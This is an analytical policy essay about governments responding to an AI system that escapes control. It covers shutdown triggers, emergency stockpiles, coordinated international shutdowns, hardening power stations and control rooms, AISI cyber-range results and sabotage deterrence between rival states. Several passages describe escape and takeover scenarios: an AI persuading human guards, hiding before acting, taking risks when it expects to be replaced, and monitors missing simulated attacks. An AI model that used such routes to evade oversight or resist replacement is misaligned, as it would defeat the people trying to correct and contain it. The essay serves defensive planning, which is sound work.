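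Gruetzemacher's proposed trigger could make the delay worse. He would move to a higher class of containment once the system's damage to society was roughly as large as the damage the containment would do. If this means damage already done, the trigger comes too late for anything that grows fast. Suppose the damage starts at £1 billion and doubles every day, and a national shutdown would cost £500 billion. The damage would pass £500 billion after nine days and reach about £2 trillion if the shutdown took two more days to carry out. A forecast of the damage would be a better trigger, though a minister would find it harder to defend in public.

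Automatic circuit breakers avoid the problem because they work without anyone's approval. OpenAI has moved in this direction since the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). After an alert, its responders must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the evaluation continued because of uncertainty about an alert, but the new rule would have required responders to pause it. OpenAI wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown with no human involvement. It also says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but this is the company's own estimate, made after studying the case closely.

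A rule like this suits a developer better than a country. The invented monitoring figures used earlier would produce about 1,010 alerts a year, interrupting work nearly three times a day. One company could tolerate that, but a country could not if each alert closed part of a national network. A circuit breaker also works only if the problem is detected. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

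Gruetzemacher would therefore generally keep automatic triggers out of Class 2, where a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe. He might make an exception, with extremely high thresholds, for an incident that has already damaged people's ability to respond. The staff who control power and networks might also need standing instructions in case they can't reach their leaders.

### Stocks that make a shutdown bearable

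Leaders could also act earlier if a shutdown did less harm. If preparation reduced that harm from 20% of the possible loss to 5% in the calculation above, ordering a shutdown would be worthwhile on any day of the first week. This is a strong argument for stocks of food, medicine and backup power, even though they wouldn't stop an AI system directly. As Gruetzemacher argues, leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they expect to be able to manage the harm.

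Stocks also determine how long a shutdown can last, because it has to end when the first essential supply runs out. Neutralising the system might take weeks, and reconnecting early would give it another chance. Suppose, again with invented figures, that removing the system takes 14 days, and that the country has enough medicine for 20 days, food for 10 and fuel for hospital generators for 4. The government would have to reconnect on day 4. Doubling the food stock alone would not change that, and tripling the fuel alone would extend the shutdown only to day 10, when the food runs out, which is still too early. Planners therefore have to compare all the supplies to find out which one to increase first.

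Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He says no state has acted on their work. Medical supply chains also need attention, and countries with cold winters may be especially vulnerable to losing natural gas. He doubts that existing government plans could cope with a nationwide crisis.

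He also hopes that good preparation would deter an adversarial system, since it would have to expect a drastic response. This hope is much more speculative. He points out that a system that expected its developer to replace it soon might take large risks anyway. Better preparation might also lead a system to hide for longer before it acted.

Once the threat has gone, a government with adequate stocks could concentrate on restoring its own institutions, digital infrastructure, finance and supply chains. Gruetzemacher would consider even a fast recovery inadequate if it restored electricity but concentrated power in a few hands or closed off future choices. The time limits on emergency powers that the Cato Institute recommends would help prevent this, but a legislature has to be able to meet and vote while the networks are down. Otherwise the powers might expire before officials had removed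 the system, or continue unchecked.

AI companies are also preparing for a major cyberattack, but their planning focuses on educating members of Congress, who might legislate in a hurry afterwards. Curi reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers privately work through scenarios in which an attack cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told her outlet that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable.

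### When the system keeps running elsewhere

A country could do all of this well and still fail because copies of the system survive abroad. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a nation could manage a deeply embedded system only with other nations' cooperation or by violating their sovereignty. If the system is running in 20 countries, and each independently has a 95% chance of removing every copy on its territory, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Even if each had a 99% chance, the chance that all succeed would be only about 82%. A single failure would leave copies that could spread back to the other countries when they reconnect.

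A country that had removed every copy at home could stay disconnected from other countries. That would give it some protection, but its stocks would keep shrinking, and it would still suffer if the system disrupted the foreign trade it depended on.

Timing is another difficulty. A country with a month's supplies might shut down on the first serious evidence, while a neighbour with three days' supplies waited for proof. Copies of the system could survive on the neighbour's computers and spread back later, so the first country would have gone through a shutdown that achieved little. Every government would also be tempted to let others shut down first, since it would benefit from their shutdowns without the disruption of its own.

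Technical measures would still require countries to coordinate. Axios cites a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for chips that run only with valid authorisation. Officials could withhold authorisation to deny an uncontrolled system the computers it needed. But the countries with access to cutting-edge chips would first have to make sure that every one contained the mechanism, and engineers would have to harden it against sophisticated attempts to bypass it.

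Gruetzemacher proposes that governments negotiate protocols for simultaneous shutdowns before they need them. Vermeer examined what one country could do alone, but he also recommended coordination with partners. In all four of RAND's sessions, the players decided that they would need international cooperation, including China's. Governments would have to agree on who shuts down what, on whose evidence and in what order. Such an agreement would not restrict AI development, so governments might accept it more readily than a limit, but no state could put it in place alone.

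## Can critical infrastructure be hardened against a hostile AI system?

Critical infrastructure has to be hardened years before any AI system escapes, in the hope that an escaped system could not seize or wreck enough of what people depend on to make its position permanent.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligent system would have to obey the laws of physics and mathematics, and that engineers could build reliable safeguards on those limits. Many people who worry about superintelligence doubt that any defence could hold against it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater disagree, but they call their argument a hypothesis and want engineers to test it. Their essay summarises a RAND report, and Vermeer also wrote the assessment of electromagnetic pulses and internet shutdowns.

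### Limits that no intelligence removes

Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow their method from ordinary security engineering. Designers start with primitives, basic building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics, and combine them into protocols. They then add practices that keep the protocols usable and write a threat model, a precise description of what the attacker can do. Engineers can treat superintelligence as a very demanding threat model and ask what would be secure enough against it.

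In one example, Alice sends Bob a secret message, and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan gains more and more abilities, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics. Alice and Bob respond by moving their keys offline, shielding their equipment against stray signals, adopting encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally using a one-time pad.

Most encryption is secure because finding the key would take too much work. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. A computer that tried 10³⁰ of them every second, far more than any real machine, would need over 10³⁹ years to try them all. But nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, and a superintelligence might find one.

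A one-time pad leaves no shortcut to find. Suppose Alice wants to send the digit 7, and she and Bob already share a secret random digit, 5. She adds the two, drops the ten, and sends 2. AIvan sees the 2, but any of the ten digits could have produced it, each with a different and equally likely key. For a message *M* and its encrypted form *C*,

*P*(*M* | *C*) = *P*(*M*),

so intercepting *C* tells him nothing about *M*, however intelligent he is. The proof requires a key that is truly random, secret, as long as the message and never reused.

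AIvan would therefore have to get the key from Alice or Bob. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect attackers to turn to people in this way, and they see this as an advantage for the defence, because persuasion may fail and the person may report the attempt. They would make such attacks harder still by requiring several people to approve an action, or by splitting a secret so that no one person can reveal it. They want every attack to take more time and resources and be easier to detect, but they don't promise perfect security.

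*The Power of Intelligence* describes how tiny uncertainties in a chaotic system grow until no amount of intelligence can predict its large-scale motion. An AI system therefore could not calculate a long chain of events in advance and set it going. It would have to watch and adjust, which would give defenders more to notice. This would not necessarily stop it from succeeding, since human armies have always had to work this way and still win wars.

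### From a secret message to a power station

A message is unusually easy to protect because it stays secret even if it never arrives. A power station has to keep running, respond to its staff and exchange signals with the rest of the grid. Defences that locked everyone out would cause the same loss of control as an attack. Its safeguards therefore have to guarantee that people can still switch equipment on and off, which a one-time pad does not do.

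Gruetzemacher tries to apply the RAND hypothesis to infrastructure. He writes that "we do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system" if the equipment depends on constraints the system cannot get round. Experts would first list every scenario in which people could never regain control. They would then work out which conditions keep recovery possible, and change the infrastructure to make sure those conditions hold.

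His examples are power stations with a physical shutdown and robots that need regular authorisation. The robots' authorisation check would be in their hardware or firmware, where other software could not override it. Restarting a power station after a shutdown would take two people, each proving their identity physically and in more than one way. A compromised circuit breaker would disconnect by default.

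These safeguards would make infrastructure less reliable. Anyone who could jam the authorisation signal could stop every robot that relied on it, and requiring two people to attend a restart would slow repairs after a storm. The country would be accepting more frequent outages, which it can recover from, to reduce the chance of a takeover that it might not recover from.

Gruetzemacher thinks governments could begin immediately. Hardening doesn't require them to slow AI development, which is contentious, or to wait until researchers can make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. He is probably right that installing a manual switch at a power station would be politically easier than pausing AI development. The whole programme would be harder, because experts in many fields would have to keep revising the list of scenarios, at great expense, and he does not know which organisation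 could manage this. He also worries that legislators might design the defences for human attackers and assume that they would stop an AI.

### Ten guards and a thousand sites

Requiring several people to agree can look extremely secure on paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people must approve a dangerous action and an AI system can deceive or persuade each of them with a probability of 0.5. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten fail is

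0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

or about once in 1,000 attempts. Nobody knows the real probability for a superintelligence. In informal experiments in the 2000s, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting him out. He often succeeded, but some gatekeepers refused.

Most of the protection comes from the assumption of independence. Ten colleagues probably share a manager, a phone system and the same training. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one thing defeats them all, such as a forged order that looks genuine to everyone. The chance of failure becomes

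0.05 + (0.95 × 1/1,024) = 5.1%.

Ten more guards from the same office would hardly change this. Guards who work for different organisations and check orders through separate channels would be better.

The number of sites matters as well. If a country has 1,000 sites and each fails once in 1,000 attacks, the chance that at least one fails when all are attacked is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

To get the chance of any site failing below 1%, each site would need about 17 independent guards instead of ten. Whether a single failure is serious depends on the site. At a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses, it could be. A grid that can spare any four power stations is in trouble only if five or more fail, and the chance of that is about 0.4%. But if all the power stations used the same controller with the same flaw, they could all fail together, however many spares the grid had.

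The 63% also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. Suppose the system attacks one site at a time, and some failed attempts raise an alarm that leads the remaining sites to shut it out. If each site falls with probability *p*, and a share *r* of failed attempts raise an effective alarm, the chance that a site falls before the alarm is

*p* / (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)).

| Failed attempts that raise an effective alarm | Chance that a site falls first |
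|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 1% | about 9% |
| 10% | about 1% |
| 50% | about 0.2% |

This strongly supports Vermeer and Heitzenrater's approach, because imperfect guards can protect a country well if they report what happens to them. But someone has to act on the reports, and OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after they received an alert on 27 June. A system that could run many copies of itself might also approach all 1,000 sites at once, and then no alarm would come in time to help the others.

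### Safeguards that people have already beaten

People have already defeated several of these safeguards without help from a superintelligence. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant even though the plant's control systems were air-gapped, meaning they had no connection to the internet. Shielding a room does not stop an employee from carrying information out, and encryption does not protect data once somebody hands over the key. These measures seem unlikely to do better against a much more capable attacker.

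In each of these cases, the attacker got around the physical or mathematical limit without breaking it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater would expect this, since they aim to force attackers onto slower and less certain routes. Stuxnet took a lot of preparation, investigators eventually found it, and Iran went on enriching uranium. But it destroyed equipment before the operators understood why their machines were failing. An air gap therefore gives defenders useful time only if someone is watching for intruders on the protected side.

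A harder problem is that an attacker could cause a catastrophe in many ways. It could use some infrastructure as a weapon, such as by poisoning a water supply or causing an explosion at a chemical plant. Governments' nuclear weapons and the dangerous pathogens in some laboratories are other possible means. A system that killed even 1% of the population might frighten the rest into obeying it, even if most power stations still worked.

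Hardening makes an irrecoverable case recoverable only if it closes every route the system could use. Suppose there are four routes and hardening has an 80% chance of closing each, independently of the others. The chance that it closes all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. In the hypothetical comparison with an international limit, no response could match the limit unless hardening made at least 40% of irrecoverable cases recoverable. Hardening would barely reach that threshold with four routes, and with six its chance of closing them all would fall to 26%.

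The system might also invent a weapon that nobody thought to defend against. Gruetzemacher suggests monitoring equipment for genetic engineering and for atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom. He admits that such regulation is politically harder than engineering work. It could also cover only technologies that regulators already know about. Vermeer and Heitzenrater could reply that a new weapon still needs materials, energy and somewhere to make it. Those needs would probably delay the system, but a government could not work out from them how long the delay would be.

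Despite these weaknesses, hardening has an advantage over safeguards inside an AI model. A manual valve at a waterworks still works after someone has downloaded an open model and removed its safeguards. The valve also protects against criminals and foreign states, so a government could justify much of the expense even if it thought loss of control very unlikely.

### Attacks in hours, upgrades in years

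Engineers also have to finish the work before AI systems can defeat the existing defences. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete by themselves. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted, though AISI was unsure whether this marked a new trend.

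AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that the models attack. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. A month later, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that a model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, so it is the more relevant test for a power station.

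The newest result is more worrying because the simulated network had much better defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a test network with no deliberately planted attack route. Both OpenAI models in the title broke in on every completed run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reported that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said no model was originally expected to pass before 2027.

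The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to one fast run.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection but no security staff, a standard Windows defence was off, and the software lacked the latest patches. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, and both models carried out original security research that AISI had not seen from earlier models.

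Zero Energy is strong evidence against relying on networks whose security depends on nobody finding their flaws, since the models found routes that the designers did not know about. It does not test the RAND hypothesis, because no model had to persuade ten people or operate a switch that moves only by hand. Nor did any model face defenders who could notice its intrusion and disconnect it.

The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) alongside the AISI results. The NCSC told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It also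 told them to take old systems offline if they cannot repair or monitor them properly, and to make sure they can isolate compromised systems while keeping essential services running.

The NCSC's Peter Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new. This weakens the claim that hardening is politically easy. Hardly anyone campaigns against repairing software or keeping backups, yet the NCSC still has to ask organisations to do both.

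Utilities will find the NCSC's standard especially hard to meet. Their control equipment often stays in service for well over a decade, and many operators install repairs only when they can safely stop the plant. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every eight months, it will be eight times as long by the end of a two-year upgrade. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it will be about 34 times as long. These trends may not last, and longer tasks do not translate directly into more damage. But if a utility plans its defences around today's models, they will probably be out of date by the time they are finished.

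AI can help defenders too. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of their own research platform. But defenders must also fix the flaws they find. Suppose a supplier needs ten days to produce a fix, and a power company then waits 90 days for its next maintenance period to install it. If AI cuts the supplier's work to one day, the power company is still exposed for 91 days, down from 100.

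Defenders may also get a head start on criminals, because they can use the best models to find flaws before most criminals have anything as good. In July 2026 AISI found that a leading open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, was four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Its earlier evaluations, of models released between January and September 2025, had put the gap at six to ten months. Defenders would not have this head start against a frontier system that escaped from its developer. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype, so it was ahead of anything that most defenders could use.

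A company that cannot install patches within hours should probably spend more of its money on defences that do not rely on patching. Removing an unnecessary internet connection protects a pump against undiscovered flaws, and a hand-operated valve works the same way whichever AI model comes out next year. The company would lose some convenience, and its engineers might have to drive to a site they used to control from their desks, but it would not have to redo the work every few months.

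### Keeping AI away from the controls

The cheapest way to protect a control room from an AI system may be to never connect the two. Stix and colleagues recommend restrictions of this kind because experts have not agreed which abilities would let a system escape control, or how strong those abilities would have to be. A government can decide where people may use AI, and what the AI may do there, without settling those questions.

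One proposal would begin with the deployment context, meaning the setting and the task together. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps the same army choose targets. The proposal classes critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as high-stakes settings, where a malfunction could do severe harm and spread before people could react. It would rule out AI for a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

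The next two restrictions concern affordances and permissions. An affordance is something in a system's surroundings that lets it act, such as an internet connection or the means to send email. A permission is authorisation to use it. Stix and colleagues would give a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires. For instance, an AI that forecasts demand for electricity needs readings from the grid, but not a connection that could open a circuit breaker.

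Where there is a choice, removing a connection is safer than forbidding the system to use it. Software usually enforces permissions, and Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might bypass these controls or persuade people to relax them. Having no cable is much closer to the physical limits that Vermeer and Heitzenrater have in mind, although someone could still be persuaded to plug one in.

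These restrictions can also reduce harm from accidents. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that people did not intend, from "pure malfunction", in which it stops working properly. For example, when asked about a particular nonsense word, some early GPT models explained the word "distribute" instead. An error like that is harmless in a chat but might cause harm in a control room. Even if researchers solved alignment, they could not rule out every such fault in advance.

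Stix and colleagues do not expect the restrictions to last, because restricting AI means giving up more money and military advantage as it becomes more capable. They expect companies and governments to connect it to more and more things, and they compare each deployment to a roll of the dice. If each deployment independently had a 0.1% chance of a serious malfunction, the chance of at least one in 1,000 deployments would be 63%.

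There are signs that this is already happening. Hayum, Egan and Withers, in *Agent Security RFI*, a submission from the Center for a New American Security, observe that AI agents used to finish tasks quickly under meaningful human supervision, but increasingly work independently for long periods and interact with each other in complex ways. Mahmood (2026), in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, wants American agencies and the armed forces to adopt agents faster. He accepts that their security worries are legitimate, and proposes better security standards partly to keep those worries from slowing adoption.

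His plan makes sense for an agency that wants to use agents safely, but it could leave the country more exposed. Suppose better security cuts the chance of a serious malfunction from 0.1% to 0.05% per deployment, but people trust the systems more and so increase the number of deployments from 1,000 to 3,000. The chance of at least one serious malfunction then rises from 63% to 78%. To prevent this, a government would have to limit how widely people use AI in dangerous settings as well as make each use safer.

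A country can harden only the infrastructure under its own jurisdiction. Gruetzemacher concedes that many measures meant to keep recovery possible may have little effect unless countries adopt them widely. Even if one country kept AI out of its power stations and fitted every robot with an authorisation check, an escaped system might still build up resources in a country that had done neither.

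## What can a country do about AI systems developed abroad?

A country's laws bind the developers and data centres on its territory, but an AI system that escapes abroad can still reach that country over the internet. The agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal belonged to an American company, and Australian officials had no say in how that company trained or tested it.

A country's own rules reduce the worldwide risk of loss of control only in proportion to how much of the dangerous work happens within its borders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is spread evenly across frontier projects, and that a country's rules prevent 80% of the losses of control that would otherwise begin on its territory. A country with 60% of the projects would cut the worldwide risk by 48%, and one with 5% would cut it by 4%. A country with no projects would not reduce the risk at all, however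 strict its rules were.

### Three positions

The United States and China host most of the leading AI developers, so each can directly regulate, inspect and stop those within its borders. Each is still exposed to any AI system that escapes from the other's laboratories.

Some countries host large data centres but few frontier developers. Britain is roughly in this position, although the American-owned Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. These countries' governments can close a data centre, but foreign companies decide what to train there and can usually move the work elsewhere. Most countries mainly buy AI services, and their governments can decide little more than which ones to buy and what to connect them to.

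| Tool | Hosts leading developers | Hosts data centres, few developers | Mainly buys AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on market access | Can bar foreign models as well as regulate its own | Strong only if the market is large | Weak for one country alone |
| Control of chips and cloud services | Strong if the suppliers are also at home | Covers computers on its territory | Covers little beyond its own purchases |
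| Alternative suppliers | Has its own | Can run openly released models at home | Has to rent or build capacity first |
| Intelligence on foreign projects | Has large agencies of its own | Depends partly on allies | Depends mostly on allies |

A few countries don't fit the table well because they matter to the supply of chips. The Netherlands has no AI developer comparable to the leading American ones, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

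### Using customers and computers as leverage

A government can refuse to let a foreign developer sell in its market until the developer meets safety conditions. This works if the developer would lose more by leaving the market than by meeting the conditions. Suppose a developer makes $20 billion a year in profit, and a condition would cost it $1 billion a year to meet. A country that provides 2% of the profit can threaten only $400 million of it, so the developer would rather leave. A bloc that provides 20% can threaten $4 billion, so the developer would comply. Three countries that each provide 2% could also succeed if they set the same condition together, since they could jointly threaten $1.2 billion.

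If a developer can meet a condition for market access by adding a filter for local users, the condition reduces harm at home but not abroad. A condition on how the developer trains and contains its models everywhere could lower the chance of a loss of control abroad, but the government would have to check practices inside a foreign company. A rule that covers only products on sale would also miss internal prototypes.

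Chip controls affect foreign projects more directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends export licences for advanced AI chips and technical checks on where the chips are, mainly to keep them away from terrorists and hostile states. A state that controls a scarce part of the supply chain can slow a foreign project even if the project's government objects, which lowers the chance of a loss of control there as long as the project has no other source. But the controls don't slow developers that the exporting state is willing to supply, and those may include the most advanced ones.

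A country that only hosts data centres has a weaker version of this power. If it hosts 10% of the computers a developer is using for a training run and withdraws them, a 60-day run would take about 67 days (60/0.9). The developer would probably also avoid that country in future. The host could still require cloud companies to identify their large customers and to disconnect a dangerous system quickly, but that would mostly reduce the damage from systems running within its borders.

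### Nineteen days without two models

Countries that buy AI from abroad can lose access to it suddenly, as a US order showed in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. Three days later, the company received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners inside the United States and even the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. This confirms the shutdown reported in the NEPIC article, although the government had ordered the company only to exclude foreigners.

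Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the flaws found this way were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. The government's information came from a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because neither side has described the technical changes that resolved the dispute.

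The Commerce Department had acted through a private letter. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that lawyers questioned whether export controls can govern access to an AI model. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that before the order, American controls had focused on chips and the tools for making them. The department eased the restrictions on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5 and only for selected American companies and agencies. It lifted them on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day, 19 days after the order.

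The disruption was limited because Anthropic's other models kept working, and new sessions could run on the older Claude Opus 4.8. However, the same government could also block a fallback from the same company. A country could lose more if it relied on a frontier model during an emergency. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report, Anthropic reserved the unrestricted Mythos 5 for vetted government cyber-defenders and research partners. Any foreign defenders among them lost access without warning.

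The next such order may affect foreigners more. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. Developers with such controls could obey an order without cutting off their American customers, who would then have less reason to complain.

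### Would another supplier help?

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, responded to the suspension by raising the question of technological sovereignty and pointing to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips, am.ee reports. That sum could probably keep useful models running in Britain, but it would not fund frontier development for long, since a single leading project needs hardware worth billions of dollars.

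For continuity, a country needs a model that no foreign government can withdraw, even if better models exist. This could be an openly released model on computers the country owns, like the one Hugging Face used to investigate its attackers. A second American supplier would be much less useful, because one order from Washington could cover both.

Alternative suppliers mainly limit the damage at home. They might also slightly lower the risk abroad, because the American government would find it easier to shut down a dangerous model if its allies could manage without it. But a country that tried to build its own frontier developer would add another place where control could be lost. If five projects each had an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be 4.9%. A sixth project would raise it to 5.9%.

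### Watching foreign laboratories

A government that learned early of a dangerous project abroad would have time to warn utilities and disconnect vulnerable systems, reducing the damage at home. Intelligence lowers the chance of a loss of control abroad only if somebody acts on it there, for instance if a government passes the warning to the developer's own government. That may be worth doing even between rivals, because officials in the developer's country may know less than foreign spies. But intelligence agencies are often reluctant to share warnings, because doing so can reveal how they got the information.

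Governments may also fail to see the danger. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, compares AI with the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive dust from the explosion in paper filters within days or weeks, but some senior American officials did not believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence. A laboratory that reached superintelligence would leave no such trace, and Washington's surprise at the progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests that governments can misjudge even what rivals do fairly openly.

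A loss of control could be even harder to detect from outside. A foreign agency might learn that a project was large and ambitious by counting chips, measuring the site's electricity use and recruiting an employee. It would not necessarily learn that the project's safeguards had failed. Even OpenAI's leaders missed a failure of their company's safeguards in June 2026.

### Sabotage in place of a treaty

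The most ambitious option would be to stop a foreign project by force or the threat of force. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Centre for AI Safety, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their proposal, which Mazarr rejects, is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

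According to this argument, a state whose rival is close to superintelligence has a strong reason to stop the project, because the rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system and will endanger everyone if it loses control. The state probably can stop it, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres, scarce chips and companies whose security is often poor. It could spy on the project, covertly interfere with training or, at the extreme, physically attack data centres. The rival knows this and so does not try to build superintelligence.

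MAIM would therefore act as a limit on AI development that states impose on each other without a treaty. Under the proposal, states would start with threats alone and add inspections later. If it worked, it would lower the chance of a loss of control abroad, which most of the other tools barely affect. Only a few powers could use it.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state acts before the danger arrives. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Centre, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

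### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND doubt that the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is credible. As Mazarr restates their case, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also question whether a credible threat would deter. They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as it would if its rival sabotaged it, so it might as well go ahead and hope to avoid sabotage.

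A simple calculation makes the point precise. Let *V* be what a state expects to gain from superintelligence, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *k* any further loss that it suffers if sabotage succeeds. Stopping voluntarily is worth zero. The state goes ahead if

(1 − *s*)*V* > *s* × *k*.

If a foreign developer would lose only the project to successful sabotage (*k* = 0), it goes ahead unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If it values completing the project at *V* = 100 and successful sabotage would bring a further loss of *k* = 20, sabotage needs more than an 83% chance of success to deter it.

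Hendrycks and Khoja have two replies that change this result. They would have rivals escalate step by step, and protecting a project against each step takes money and effort away from research. This raises *k* and lowers *V*. They would also aim the threat at the most dangerous methods instead of at all AI development. If a state can still gain 40 by a safer route, it chooses the dangerous one only if

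100 − 120*s* > 40,

so a 50% chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter it. The numbers are invented, but the reply is a good one. It makes MAIM more plausible as a way to steer research than as a way to stop it.

### Where is the line?

The dangerous method Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They offer this as a red line that would clearly justify sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that MAIM lacks the clear line that makes nuclear deterrence work. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against the standard conditions for deterrence, including a clear red line and a credible threat, and finds that it falls short in its present form.

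Full automation is an easy line to define, but it comes very late. By the formula given earlier, research runs 20 times as fast when AI does 95% of the work. A state could stop there, keep a few people involved and truthfully say that it had not crossed the line. Once a state does cross it, there may be little time to react. The critic David Abecassis argues that a recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections are of months to years, and that states could agree on earlier lines if a recursion proved faster.

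Supporters of deterrence argue that it does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a blackout is immediately obvious to everyone, while a recursion, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, could happen inside a building without any change visible from outside.

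### A balance of AI terror

The RAND critics' most serious objection is that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. They call this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The arithmetic of false alarms supports them. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is attempting a recursion. Spies detect 90% of real attempts, and wrongly report one in 10% of the years when there is none. The chance that a report is true is

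(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%.

A state that attacked on every report would be wrong about two times in three. Covert sabotage adds the danger of misplaced blame. Karl Mueller points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the victim of a cyberattack or an assassination may not know who was responsible. A government that expected sabotage might also blame its rival for an ordinary failure in training.

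Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence could cause a war, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would fear each other's projects anyway, and that agreed steps of escalation are safer than improvised ones. They are right about the fear, but a government that believed the mutual promise of restraint Mazarr favours would have less reason to hide its data centres or treat every failure as an attack.

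Analysts disagree about how strong the fear of domination would be. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the first premise of the deterrence argument as the claim that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. The review notes that this depends on the size of the gap between the two countries, not on which is first by a week. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even very advanced AI would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. If leaders believed him, fear of domination would give them less reason for sabotage. The danger from a loss of control would remain, because it does not depend on either country being ahead.

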